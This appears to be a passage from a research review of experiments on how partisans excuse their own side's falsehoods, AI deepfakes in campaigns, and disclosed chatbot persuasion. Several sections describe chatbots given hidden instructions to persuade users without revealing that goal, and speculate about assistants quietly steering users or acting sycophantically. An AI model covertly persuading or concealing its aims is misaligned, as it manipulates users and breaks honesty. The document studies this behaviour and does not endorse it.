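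In an experiment with 713 people, liberals and conservatives largely agreed on how partisan Wooley was but drew opposite conclusions from it. The gap between the two groups' acceptability ratings was about 0.9 points among people who saw him as especially partisan, and about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, among those who saw him as much less partisan. People on his side who thought he was loyal also expected him to behave better outside politics, such as by returning lost property and not lying on tax returns.

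The last experiment, with 1,090 people, compared lying with telling the truth. Wooley either backed his position on guns with a false claim about research, or took the same position while admitting that the research didn't support it. Lying lowered his general trustworthiness from 9.08 to 7.64, on a scale from 2 to 14, and raised his partisan trustworthiness only from 1.29 to 1.59. It also lowered people's expectations of his everyday moral behavior. The estimated drop was about 7 percentage points among people on his side, half the 14-point drop among people on the other side.

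This is decent but not conclusive evidence for the theory. The experiments didn't randomly assign people to see Wooley as loyal, so those who saw him that way may have differed from the others in other ways. The lie also made him look only slightly more partisan. And because the experiments didn't include a politician without a party, they can't separate leniency toward one's own side from severity toward the other.

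### A deeper truth

Supporters may excuse a false claim about policy out of loyalty, or because they feel that it gets the details wrong but is right about something more important. Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) report surveys in *When Truth Trumps Facts* in which voters from both parties openly gave moral justifications for statements that disregarded the facts. They call this moral flexibility, to distinguish it from flexibility about what the facts are.

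The six surveys used statements by Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Joe Biden and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and told respondents that fact-checkers had found each one false. According to Rice Business' *Flexible Morals*, Trump supporters rated his statements 3.65 out of 7 on average for being based on objective evidence, 0.9 points higher than other respondents did. (MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit ‘flexible morals’ when confronting misinformation* puts the average at 3.96 and the difference at 1.15.) But when asked whether the statements were true, supporters averaged 5.2 and everyone else 2.2. Many supporters evidently didn't think a claim needed much evidence to be true.

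Respondents rated on a 7-point scale whether a statement should send the right message about American priorities or rest on objective evidence, with lower numbers favoring the message. For Ocasio-Cortez's highly misleading statement that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men, Democrats averaged 2.13 and Republicans 3.53. When the speaker was a Republican, Republicans favored the message more than Democrats did. One Biden voter defended Biden's false claim that COVID-19 vaccines stop people from spreading the disease. The voter argued that most people know no vaccine works perfectly, and that Biden was using "strong, emotional, positive language" to encourage a patriotic act.

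These surveys are good evidence that people give this kind of justification, but weaker evidence that it is why they tolerate the falsehood. A voter might decide to stand by Biden first and then look for a reason. Respondents may also use "true" to mean little more than "I agree with the general point". The deeper-truth explanation fits Galak and Critcher's finding about personal stories, since an invented episode from a politician's youth conveys nothing important about gun control. But the partisan trustworthiness explanation predicts the same result, and none of these studies distinguishes between the two.

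Supporters may even admire a lie because it is so blatant. *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) distinguishes lies that only the speaker could expose, such as a denial of an affair, from lies that everyone can see are false. The second kind openly defies the norm of telling the truth. Voters who think the political system is rigged against them may take that defiance as proof that the candidate is really on their side.

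Hahl and colleagues tested this with an invented college election about a campus alcohol ban. They randomly assigned each participant a meaningless "personality type" that matched one of the two candidates. In one version, the candidate against the ban correctly said that the research behind the ban had not been peer reviewed. In the other, he made the same claim when it was plainly false and added a sexist remark about the researchers. Hahl and colleagues also varied whether the student government was described as serving everyone or looking after its own.

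When the student government was self-serving, participants of the lying candidate's type rated him 5.61 out of 7 for authenticity, compared with 3.68 for a truthful version of the candidate. When the government served everyone, participants of his type rated the liar lower than the truthful candidate, at 3.46 to 4.46. A second experiment, in which the college favored a rising group over an established one, found the same pattern, but the liar's advantage was smaller (5.22 to 4.71). Participants of the other type never rated the liar as more authentic than the truthful candidate.

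Supporters of the candidate admired the lie only if they also had a grievance against the system. In the first experiment, the pattern was similar among Trump and Clinton voters, which suggests that grievance could have this effect in either party. However, the lie always came with the sexist remark, so either could have caused the result. The experiment also measured whether people found the candidate authentic, and someone can find a candidate authentic and still think he shouldn't have lied.

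### Useful ends and dirty opponents

People may also excuse falsehoods because they work. Ethan Poskanzer, who wrote the moral flexibility paper with Kim, told the University of Colorado Boulder that many people see such misinformation "as supporting political goals that they believe in". This could mean that people think a large benefit justifies a small wrong, or that they are reacting to what the statement stands for, whether or not it achieves anything.

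Galak and Critcher's data are evidence against the idea that people excuse falsehoods by weighing the benefits to their side. In a supplementary study, they found no support for the idea that people excuse policy falsehoods because these are better at getting laws passed or politicians reelected. In the 907-person study of the voting tweet, some participants read that an error by Wooley kept voters from seeing the tweet until after the election, when it could no longer affect the result. The partisan gap was no smaller among these participants. A null result can't rule out a modest effect, but the gap should have shrunk if people were excusing the tweet for its benefits.

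The nudge experiments fit the second meaning better. Participants' opinion of the aim affected how they rated the technique, even though they were told to ignore it. Similarly, people who approve of a cause may judge falsehoods that serve it less harshly.

People also defend their side by saying that the other side does it too. The supplementary study tested one form of this excuse, in which people are more lenient toward policy falsehoods because these make them think the other party's politicians lie more. It found no support for this explanation, but it was far from a full test because no participants first read that the opposing party had run a dishonest campaign. Someone who had read that might well think her own party would be foolish to hold back. A convincing experiment would vary which party lied first.

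### Sincerity as a kind of honesty

People also disagree about whether honesty means getting the facts right or saying what one really believes. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain and the United States, with 1,537 people in the final samples, that tested whether seeing honesty as sincerity makes people more tolerant of democratic norm violations. Participants read about a character who valued either sincerity or accuracy. They then rated, from that character's perspective, how acceptable it was for a fictitious politician to be dishonest, incite the public or expand his own power.

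In all four experiments, participants tolerated dishonesty more from the sincerity perspective than from the accuracy perspective, with small to medium effects. The fourth experiment recruited equal numbers of people from the left and the right. Averaged over the three kinds of conduct, taking the accuracy perspective lowered tolerance by 0.63 points on a 7-point scale on the left and by 0.35 points on the right. Among right-wing participants, the effect on tolerance of dishonesty was not statistically significant.

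The design makes these effects hard to interpret. Participants were partly playing a role, and someone answering as a character who values sincerity will sound more forgiving of inaccuracy. Mr. Smith's style also changed to match the perspective, so the sincerity groups judged a politician who spoke his mind, while the accuracy groups judged one who stuck to facts. The difference could come from the standard participants applied, the politician they judged, or both.

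Mr. Smith had no party either, so the experiments provide no direct evidence of an own-side gap. Sincerity could produce such a gap only if people saw their own politicians as more sincere or applied the sincerity standard only to them. Galak and Critcher found that people were more likely to assume their own side's politician believed his false claim, but the gap in acceptability remained after adjusting for that assumption. Sincerity can therefore explain part of the leniency toward one's own side, but probably not all of it.

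### What should carry over to AI

An AI has no party membership or record of fighting for a cause, so people may feel no loyalty toward it. The first nudge experiment suggests they could still excuse its hidden influence if they like the aim. The experiment named no politician or party, but people still judged nudges differently because some liked the aim and others disliked it. Liberals could be similarly lenient toward a chatbot that quietly steers users toward enrolling in food stamps, even if they know nothing about who built it.

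Partisan trustworthiness, by contrast, requires someone who can be loyal. If a campaign runs the chatbot, its supporters can see the campaign as fighting for them, much as they would a politician. People have less reason to see a technology company this way, because a company that slants its assistant toward one party this year may do the opposite after the next election. A sycophantic assistant offers even less evidence of loyalty, at least to a user who realizes it would have agreed just as readily with her opponents. If Galak and Critcher are right, the own-side gap should be larger for a campaign's AI than for a company's when the conduct is the same.

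People's tolerance should also depend on the kind of falsehood. They will probably forgive a chatbot that invents a statistic in favor of their party's tax plan more readily than an AI-voiced phone call that sends the other party's voters to the wrong polling place. Supporters might think a deepfake of an opponent conveys a deeper truth about that person, or they might see it as a dirty trick with no connection to the party's program. Research on spoken falsehoods doesn't settle which reaction is more likely.

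AI also changes which excuses are available. A politician who repeats a false number is innocent only if they believed it, but a campaign that uses AI can blame the software, sometimes truthfully. If partisans are as uneven in accepting this excuse as they were in assuming that Wooley believed his claims, AI could widen the gap between how they judge the two sides. But it is hard to excuse a chatbot's claims as sincere, because it argues for whatever its instructions specify.

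Admiration for blatant lies probably extends only to AI content that is obviously fake, such as a video of an opponent in a prison uniform that a candidate posts to provoke outrage. A chatbot with secret instructions doesn't openly defy anyone, because its influence depends on people not knowing about it.

The nudge experiments are also a reason to read polls on AI cautiously. If supporters of the two parties agree about "AI manipulation" when a survey doesn't say who benefits, they could still disagree about the first real case.

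## How people react when their own party uses AI to deceive

Partisans seem to judge their own party's AI fakes less harshly than the other party's, but neither supporters nor opponents think much less of a party for using them. The main evidence comes from Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, who ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024. They suspect that motivated reasoning keeps supporters from punishing their own party. That doesn't easily explain why people with no reason to protect the party didn't punish it either.

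### Deception without a party label

In the first study, 1,199 adults read short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI. The descriptions named no party. Respondents rated on 7-point scales how much they agreed that each use worried them a lot and that it was "not how political campaigns should act". The second statement measures norm violation, meaning conduct that people say breaks the accepted rules of political competition. For eight of the fifteen uses, the table gives the percentage of respondents who answered above the midpoint.

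| Use of AI by a campaign | Worried | Saw a norm violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake social media posts from supposed supporters | 76 | 70 |
| Deepfakes that flatter the campaign's own candidate | 72 | 69 |
| Deepfakes that make an opponent look bad | 72 | 68 |
| Robocalls posing as the candidate or a volunteer | 69 | 64 |
| Lifelike digital characters that present the campaign's positions | 68 | 64 |
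| Ads tailored to each voter | 64 | 58 |
| Transcribing meetings and speeches | 54 | 53 |
| Planning routes for door-to-door volunteers | 50 | 48 |

People disliked deception most, but more than half also thought that campaigns shouldn't use AI to transcribe meetings. Much of the objection is evidently to AI itself, with deception adding perhaps 15 percentage points. Respondents also rated a talking character that openly promotes the campaign almost the same as a robocall that impersonates the candidate. The character was supposed to look and sound very real, and some respondents may have considered that deceptive too.

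The second study tested what people think after learning about one kind of use. Jungherr and colleagues randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about AI-made videos of opponents doing things they never did, AI for routine campaign work, or AI for tailoring messages to voters, or to read nothing. Each text said that candidates from all parties did this. Everyone then rated the statement "Using AI is not how political campaigns should act." Agreement averaged 5.82 among those who had read about fake videos, 4.41 among those who had read about routine work, and 4.20 among those who had read about tailored messages.

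The people who read nothing averaged 5.17, closer to the deception group than to either of the others. Many of them probably had deepfakes in mind already. Jungherr and colleagues also analyzed 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections and found that 64 percent dealt with deceptive uses, compared with 9 percent for campaign work or voter outreach. So answers to survey questions about "AI in campaigns" largely reflect views on deception, even if the questions don't mention it.

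### The same fake from either party

In the third study, which named a party, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 people from Prolific, an online panel, in roughly equal groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A third of each group read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make videos of opponents in fictional scenarios, such as making controversial statements. Another third read the same text about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing.

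The full estimates are in the appendix to the preprint *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025). The table shows how much each text shifted people's average answers, compared with people in the same political group who read nothing. All three answers were on 7-point scales.

| Who judged | Whose deception | Norm violation | Worry | Liking for the deceiving party |
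|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democratic | +0.56 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Democrats | Republican | +0.84 | +1.02 | −0.08 |
| Republicans | Republican | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Republicans | Democratic | +0.54 | +0.43 | −0.02 |
| Independents | Democratic | +0.50 | +0.59 | −0.09 |
| Independents | Republican | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.11 |

Both parties' supporters agreed more strongly that campaigns shouldn't use AI after reading about their own party's fakes, though for Republicans the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Republicans who read about Republican fakes were no more worried than Republicans who had read nothing. None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. The study's central result is that partisans objected to the conduct but didn't like their party any less.

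Jungherr and colleagues compared each text with no text, but measuring the own-side gap requires comparing the two texts with each other. Democrats' sense of a norm violation rose by 0.28 points more when the text described Republican deception, and Republicans' rose by 0.31 points more when it described Democratic deception. The gaps in worry were 0.34 points for Democrats and 0.37 for Republicans. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that both norm-violation gaps are real and lie between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The two parties' gaps are almost identical, although the true difference could be as large as about 0.3 points in either direction.

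The 0.3-point gap is less than half the gap Galak and Critcher found for politicians' false claims about policy. This doesn't show that people are more even-handed about AI, because the statement respondents rated mentions neither a party nor deception. A Republican who is furious about Democratic deepfakes but sees nothing wrong with AI-written speeches could reasonably give the statement a middling score. The question resembles the nudge experiments, in which people read a partisan example and then judged the technique in general. The gap would probably have been larger if respondents had rated the videos instead of the statement.

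The wording also weakens the claim that partisans condemn their own party's deception. After reading the text, they agreed a little more that AI has no place in campaigns, but they already agreed with that before reading anything (5.19 for Democrats and 5.11 for Republicans). Someone can conclude from the text that AI is bad for politics without blaming her party for using it.

It is harder to tell whether partisans are lenient toward their own side or severe toward the other, because none of them read a version in which the deception helped neither side. Independents are an imperfect substitute. Republicans reacted to Democratic fakes about as strongly as independents did, but much less strongly to Republican ones (0.23, against 0.62 for independents), which looks like leniency toward their own side. Democrats also reacted to Democratic fakes about as strongly as independents did, but more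 strongly to Republican ones (0.84), which looks like severity toward the other side. This is weak evidence, because the difference between Democrats and independents on Republican fakes is small enough to be chance, and many independents lean toward a party.

### Nobody imposed a penalty

Jungherr and colleagues expected opponents and independents, but not supporters, to impose a favorability penalty on a party that used AI to deceive (that is, to like the party less after learning what it did). In their interpretation, partisans disapprove of deceptive AI in principle but won't penalize their own party for it, partly because of partisan loyalty and motivated reasoning.

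Party loyalty does not seem to explain the reactions to Democratic fakes. Democrats who read about them liked the Democratic Party 0.12 points less, a larger drop than among independents (0.09) or Republicans (0.02), though all three drops are within chance. The reactions to Republican fakes fit the loyalty explanation better, since Republicans liked the Republican Party slightly more and Democrats liked it slightly less. But that difference of 0.22 points is also within chance, and independents moved in the same direction as Republicans.

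The opponents' result is weak evidence either way, because their ratings were already low and couldn't fall much further. Democrats who had read nothing rated the Republican Party at 1.99 on a scale that starts at 1, and Republicans rated the Democratic Party at 2.52. Independents' ratings are more informative because they started higher, at 2.71 for the Republican Party and 3.39 for the Democratic Party. Independents could have marked either party down, but they marked down neither.

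The study estimated twelve effects on party ratings, and one was statistically significant. Oddly, Republicans who read about Republican deception liked the *Democratic* Party 0.19 points less. Perhaps they reacted to an accusation against their side by thinking worse of the accusers, or perhaps the description of opponents behaving badly stayed with them even though it was fictional. The result could also be luck, since twelve independent tests of effects that don't exist have about a 46 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

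Jungherr and colleagues decided in advance that 0.216 standard deviations was the smallest change worth caring about, then used equivalence tests to check whether the data were inconsistent with an effect at least that large. For every nonsignificant result, they were. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for Democrats' view of their own party still includes a drop of 0.28 points, nearly 5 percent of the scale's length. A Democratic campaign might lose about as much goodwill from a deepfake as Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot won for its candidate, although the two experiments used different scales. Among Republicans, the interval runs from −0.03 to +0.31, so it includes only a very small penalty from their own voters.

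### Why opinions of the parties may not have moved

People form their opinion of a party over years, from its record on issues such as taxes, abortion and war. One paragraph about unnamed candidates is unlikely to change that opinion much, even if the conduct disgusts the reader. Asking people to rate a specific candidate who had admitted making a specific fake would be a more sensitive measure. So would asking them to choose between that candidate and a primary rival, because they could punish the candidate without helping the other party.

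Many respondents may also have assumed already that politicians cheat, so reading about one more method would have given them no reason to lower their opinion of the parties. In the third study, the average respondent in every group agreed slightly that campaigns often resort to illegal activities to win, and independents and Republicans tended to disagree that most campaigns compete fairly.

The text was mild, describing the videos as "frequently captivating" and some as popular with groups that parties find hard to reach. It told respondents that the videos were pure fiction but not whether viewers knew that. Some respondents may therefore have pictured obvious satire, which is not deception in the sense used here. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that the text would make people see less potential for AI to interest and engage voters. Instead, it made them see more in all six comparisons,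 significantly so in five.

Inattention doesn't explain the result. At least 85 percent of each group correctly identified what the AI had been used for, and at least 91 percent remembered which party had used it. But the published measures don't cover whether respondents believed the report, so some may have dismissed it as a hostile accusation instead of excusing the conduct.

Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that short written descriptions may understate the effect of vivid videos, repeated exposure and weeks of news coverage. That seems right for the first big scandal but is less obvious for later ones, since people may get used to fakes as they become common. The partisan samples were also not meant to be representative, and the fieldwork took place when most Americans had heard of political deepfakes but few campaigns had used them in paid advertising.

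### Voters blame the technology

Learning about deceptive AI did change people's views on AI itself. In the second study, 38 percent of those who had read about fake videos agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and remain banned for now, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing. Agreement was about 31 percent among those who had read about tailored messages and about 32 percent among those who had read about routine campaign work.

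Reading three short paragraphs about campaign videos raised support for halting an entire technology by nine points, which is a large effect for so little text. The same text raised support for stricter oversight of AI in elections from 4.90 to 5.51 on a 7-point scale. A broader index of support for AI regulation rose by only 0.20 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.058). The index included a milder proposal for strict government supervision of powerful AI, so the text doesn't seem to have increased support for every kind of rule.

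The third study reproduced the rise only among Democrats. Their support for a halt rose from 28 percent to 40 percent after they read about Republican fakes and to 35 percent after they read about Democratic ones. Republicans started at 39 percent, stayed there after reading about their own party's fakes, and rose to 44 percent after reading about Democratic ones. That increase could be due to chance, as could the increases of three to four points among independents. Supporters of both parties moved about five points further when the other side was responsible, but neither difference is large enough to establish that people tolerate deception more from their own side.

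Respondents also rated whether AI regulation should focus on safety (1) or innovation (7). Democrats moved 0.28 points toward safety after reading about Republican deception and hardly moved after reading about their own party's. Republicans who read about Republican deception moved 0.27 points toward innovation. A summary table in the preprint lists this result as support for the prediction that they would favor safety, but a positive change on this scale is a move toward innovation.

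If that result holds up, it is more troubling than the missing favorability penalty, because it would mean that catching a party using AI to deceive makes its supporters less interested in safety rules. The result is uncertain because the study tested many outcomes, and Republicans also moved slightly toward innovation (0.14 points, not significant) after reading about Democrats. They may have disliked the tone of a text that seemed to warn them about AI. A replication should ask about a specific rule, such as a ban on unlabeled deepfakes in campaign ads, and vary which party had just broken it.

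Confidence in elections also fell, but only in some groups. Democrats rated elections as less fair after reading about Republican fakes (by 0.21 points), and independents did so after reading about Democratic ones (by 0.23). Republicans' ratings didn't change after reading about either party's fakes, and the second study found no effect. Part of the damage from a campaign's deepfakes may therefore fall on everyone else, including AI developers who had nothing to do with them.

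### AI fakes in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns behaved in 2026 as though they expected little punishment. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 elections. By early October 2026, its directors put the figure at about $80 million on almost 170 ads (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). An updated count through October 11 was more than $137 million on 220 videos (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total after the election was $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

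These totals include harmless uses of AI, such as a stock shot of a handshake, so they don't measure deception. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers looked for news reports about AI ads, disclaimers, and images that their coders recognized as AI-made. They describe the result as an undercount, and it probably also overrepresents the most provocative ads, because those attract news coverage. In the September count, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer about AI, and these accounted for 78 percent of the spending.

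One of the ads came from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. As Rogelberg describes it, an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that the ad was a lie about a candidate and that he had tried to outlaw such deepfakes. Other Republican ads placed opponents beside unpopular national Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

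Party officials have sometimes defended fakes openly. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, published a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying that every day of a government shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera. The committee's communications director answered critics by saying that AI was here to stay and campaigns had to adapt. The video carried a small AI label, and its defenders could argue that the quotation was real. That argument resembles voters' excuse that a politician's false statement conveys a deeper truth, although in this case the footage was fabricated rather than the words.

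The closest Democratic case is a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had done work for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, commissioned the call and defended it as a warning about the dangers of AI. Phillips's campaign condemned it. The two cases differ in more than party, since one was a party committee attacking the other party and the other was a lone consultant interfering in his own party's primary. The excuses also differed, with the committee defending the content of its fake and Kramer defending his motive.

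Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told *Fortune* that Republicans use more AI because their voters view it more favorably, following leaders such as Donald Trump who support the industry. Jungherr and colleagues' data from 2024 don't fit this well. Among participants given nothing to read, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about AI in campaigns (4.99 and 4.94), and Republicans were more likely to want AI development halted. Attitudes may have changed since then. The data give slightly better support to a narrower version of Ridout's explanation, that Republican campaigns have less to fear from their own voters. After reading about their own party's fakes, Republicans liked their party more (by 0.14 points) and Democrats liked theirs less (by 0.12), but that contrast is borderline and nobody predicted it.

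Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos and hoped that voters' dislike of such videos would hurt Republicans, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). The 2024 experiment suggests that this strategy was unlikely to make people think less of the Republican Party as a whole. The experiment has little bearing on whether a candidate like Talarico could win sympathy by showing voters a specific fake of himself.

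Because most of these ads are Republican, ordinary polls about "AI ads" can't show whether one party's supporters favor their own side more than the other's do. In the third study, after reading about Republican fakes, Democrats rated the norm violation at 6.03 on average and Republicans at 5.34, a difference of 0.69 points. After reading about Democratic fakes, Democrats averaged 5.75 and Republicans 5.65. A poll taken during the 2026 campaign could easily find Republicans far more relaxed about AI ads than Democrats, but most of that difference might disappear if the Democratic Party had been running the ads.

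## How people react when told that a chatbot is biased or trying to persuade them

Telling people in advance that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them rules out the possibility that some object less because they didn't notice the persuasion. Experiments published in 2026 show that people resist persuasion they know about and think less of the campaign behind it. In one of these experiments, people who already agreed with the chatbot were more forgiving. But nobody seems to have tested how people react to a chatbot that openly works for their own party.

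### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-5.6, to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. If someone already agreed with the policy, the chatbot was supposed to make them agree more strongly.

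Everyone used the same chatbot, but the information around it varied. One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second saw a card and a banner with the European Union's official "AI generated" label. A third saw the same label plus an intent disclosure, which is a notice that the AI has instructions to persuade the user, along with what it is trying to persuade them of. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal.

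Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group without a label, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group with the intent disclosure. The AI label probably made no difference because 98 percent of the group without a label also knew that they had talked to an AI. In that group, 29.5 percent mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Compared with the AI label alone, the intent disclosure raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points on a 7-point scale. It also lowered the acceptability of the campaign's methods by 0.34 points and raised support for penalties by 0.35. People silently argued with the chatbot more and felt about 5 points colder toward it on a 100-point scale, but they didn't become significantly angrier. Average anger stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group.

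People reacted mildly to learning that a campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose. A person who started out neutral on the policy and read the disclosure would still rate the campaign's methods at about 4.5 out of 7, on the acceptable side of the midpoint. The "penalties" were mild too. The questions covered whether such an organization is untrustworthy, harms its own cause, deserves support and should be held publicly accountable, and none mentioned a fine or a ban.

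Two features of the experiment may have softened people's judgment. An automated fact-check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so people were mostly judging concealment rather than false claims. Some participants may also have given the campaign credit for being open, although the notice came from the researchers. A campaign would not get that credit if its secret instructions leaked to the press.

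### Supporters were more forgiving

The chatbot always argued for the policy, so it was on the side of participants who already supported it. Across the three groups, these participants saw less manipulation, found the campaign more acceptable and wanted weaker penalties. The table shows what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's estimates imply for a moderate opponent, who rated the policy at 25 out of 100 before the conversation, and a moderate supporter, who rated it at 75.

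| 7-point scale | Opponent, no notice | Supporter, no notice | Opponent, intent disclosed | Supporter, intent disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation was manipulative | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Campaign's methods are acceptable | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Campaign deserves penalties | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The supporter finds the campaign 0.72 points more acceptable than the opponent does. This gap is about twice the effect of the disclosure, so a supporter who had read the chatbot's secret instructions would still find the campaign more acceptable than an opponent who knew nothing about them.

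This result is the closest that any experiment on disclosed AI persuasion comes to an own-side gap, but it doesn't yet show that the gap survives disclosure. The estimates come from a statistical model in which prior support has the same effect in all three groups, so the gap in the table has to be the same with and without the notice. Supporters were also less aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Without the notice, some of their leniency could be because they didn't realize this, as the research on sycophantic chatbots would predict.

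If people were lenient toward a chatbot on their side only because they didn't notice it was trying to persuade them, telling them so should shrink the difference between supporters and opponents. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report this test for anger and counterarguing. Without a notice, a full supporter was 0.52 points less angry than a neutral person. When people were told of the chatbot's intent to persuade, the difference was 0.30 points. For counterarguing, the difference grew from 1.03 points to 1.17. Neither change was statistically significant.

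Disclosure may still affect the two sides differently. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in anger runs from about −0.05 to +0.49, so the anger gap could have stayed the same or nearly disappeared. Anger was also so low overall that there was little room for differences. The same test would be more useful for acceptability and penalties. The published analyses don't include it, but the data are public, so anyone could run it.

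Opponents also spent several minutes with a chatbot that contradicted them, while supporters heard more reasons for what they already thought. Secretly changing someone's view may be worse than secretly reinforcing it, in which case supporters were right to be less bothered. Randomly assigning the policies makes it less likely that supporters were just easygoing people, but it doesn't remove this difference between the conversations.

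Finally, the experiment measured agreement with a policy, not loyalty to a party. The campaign had no party, and 27 of the policies leaned Conservative, 23 leaned Labour and 10 leaned neither way. As in the nudge experiments, liking the aim may have been enough to make people lenient. Naming a party could widen the gap by adding loyalty, or it could make little difference if people care mainly about the policy.

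### When the campaign is on the other side

Earlier in 2026, the same two researchers had studied how people judge AI outreach before experiencing it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran the same experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then imagined a campaign contacting them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it only shared information and answered questions or used persuasion techniques to change the participant's opinion.

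The table shows how each feature changed average answers on 7-point scales. All the effects are statistically significant except three on willingness to take part: the persuasion effect in the US and the AI effect in both countries.

| Outcome | Persuading, not informing: US | Persuading, not informing: UK | AI, not a human: US | AI, not a human: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
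| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Avoiding future campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People penalize persuasion and, separately, the use of AI. The two penalties are about equally large for acceptability, so people find a chatbot that only answers questions about as acceptable as a human who tries to change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that the penalties would reinforce each other, but they didn't in either country. On four of the six outcomes in the UK, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the two.

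Every participant read that the campaign "takes a position that is different from yours", so the experiment measured only what people think of the other side's persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say the penalties may be smaller when the campaign agrees with the respondent.

The researchers' explanations for the two penalties lead to different predictions about a chatbot from a person's own party. They attribute the persuasion penalty to reactance, the resistance people feel when someone threatens their freedom to think or do as they like. This penalty should shrink when people already agree with the campaign, because it poses less of a threat to their opinions. The researchers attribute the AI penalty to a belief that machines are the wrong agents for political outreach. If people hold that belief on principle, they should apply it to both sides. A Democrat might then mind less that her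 party's chatbot is trying to persuade people, but still dislike that the party is using a chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that the AI penalty isn't entirely a matter of principle. In the US, the penalty was smaller on four of the six outcomes among people who felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them on the issue. Part of the apparent objection to AI may therefore be dislike of the people using it, and that part should disappear when one's own side uses it. The pattern was not significant in the UK.

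The penalties also varied with people's politics. The AI penalty was larger among people on the left in the US, and the persuasion penalty was larger among people on the left in the UK. These results don't show whether the left and right differ in how much more they tolerate a campaign that favors their own side, because neither group judged a campaign that agreed with them.

The later chatbot experiment can't reliably fill in the own-side case missing from the imagined version, although both used the same three acceptability questions and recruited UK adults from Prolific. In the imagined version, an AI that tried to persuade people on behalf of the other side scored about 3.1. In the chatbot experiment, someone completely opposed to the policy would give the campaign about 3.7 after reading its chatbot's instructions. Both ratings are for the other side, so something else lowered the ratings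 in the imagined version. One possible reason is that participants there had picked an issue they cared about. Another is that a chatbot described as using "persuasion techniques" may sound worse than a polite one that cites statistics seems in practice. The difference of about 0.6 between the experiments is nearly as large as the one between moderate supporters and opponents, so comparing them can't give a trustworthy own-side gap.

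### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

An AI can also lean toward one party without being told to. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of telling people that ChatGPT is biased against their party. The 2,144 American participants all held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then tried to talk them out of that belief in three rounds.

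Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias and another read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. The fourth read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans in this group learned that he had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

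Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the shorter warning and by 0.86 with the longer one, which reduced persuasion by 28 percent. The share of people who abandoned their belief completely dropped from 34.4 percent to 22.1 percent. The general notice made almost no difference. People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more.

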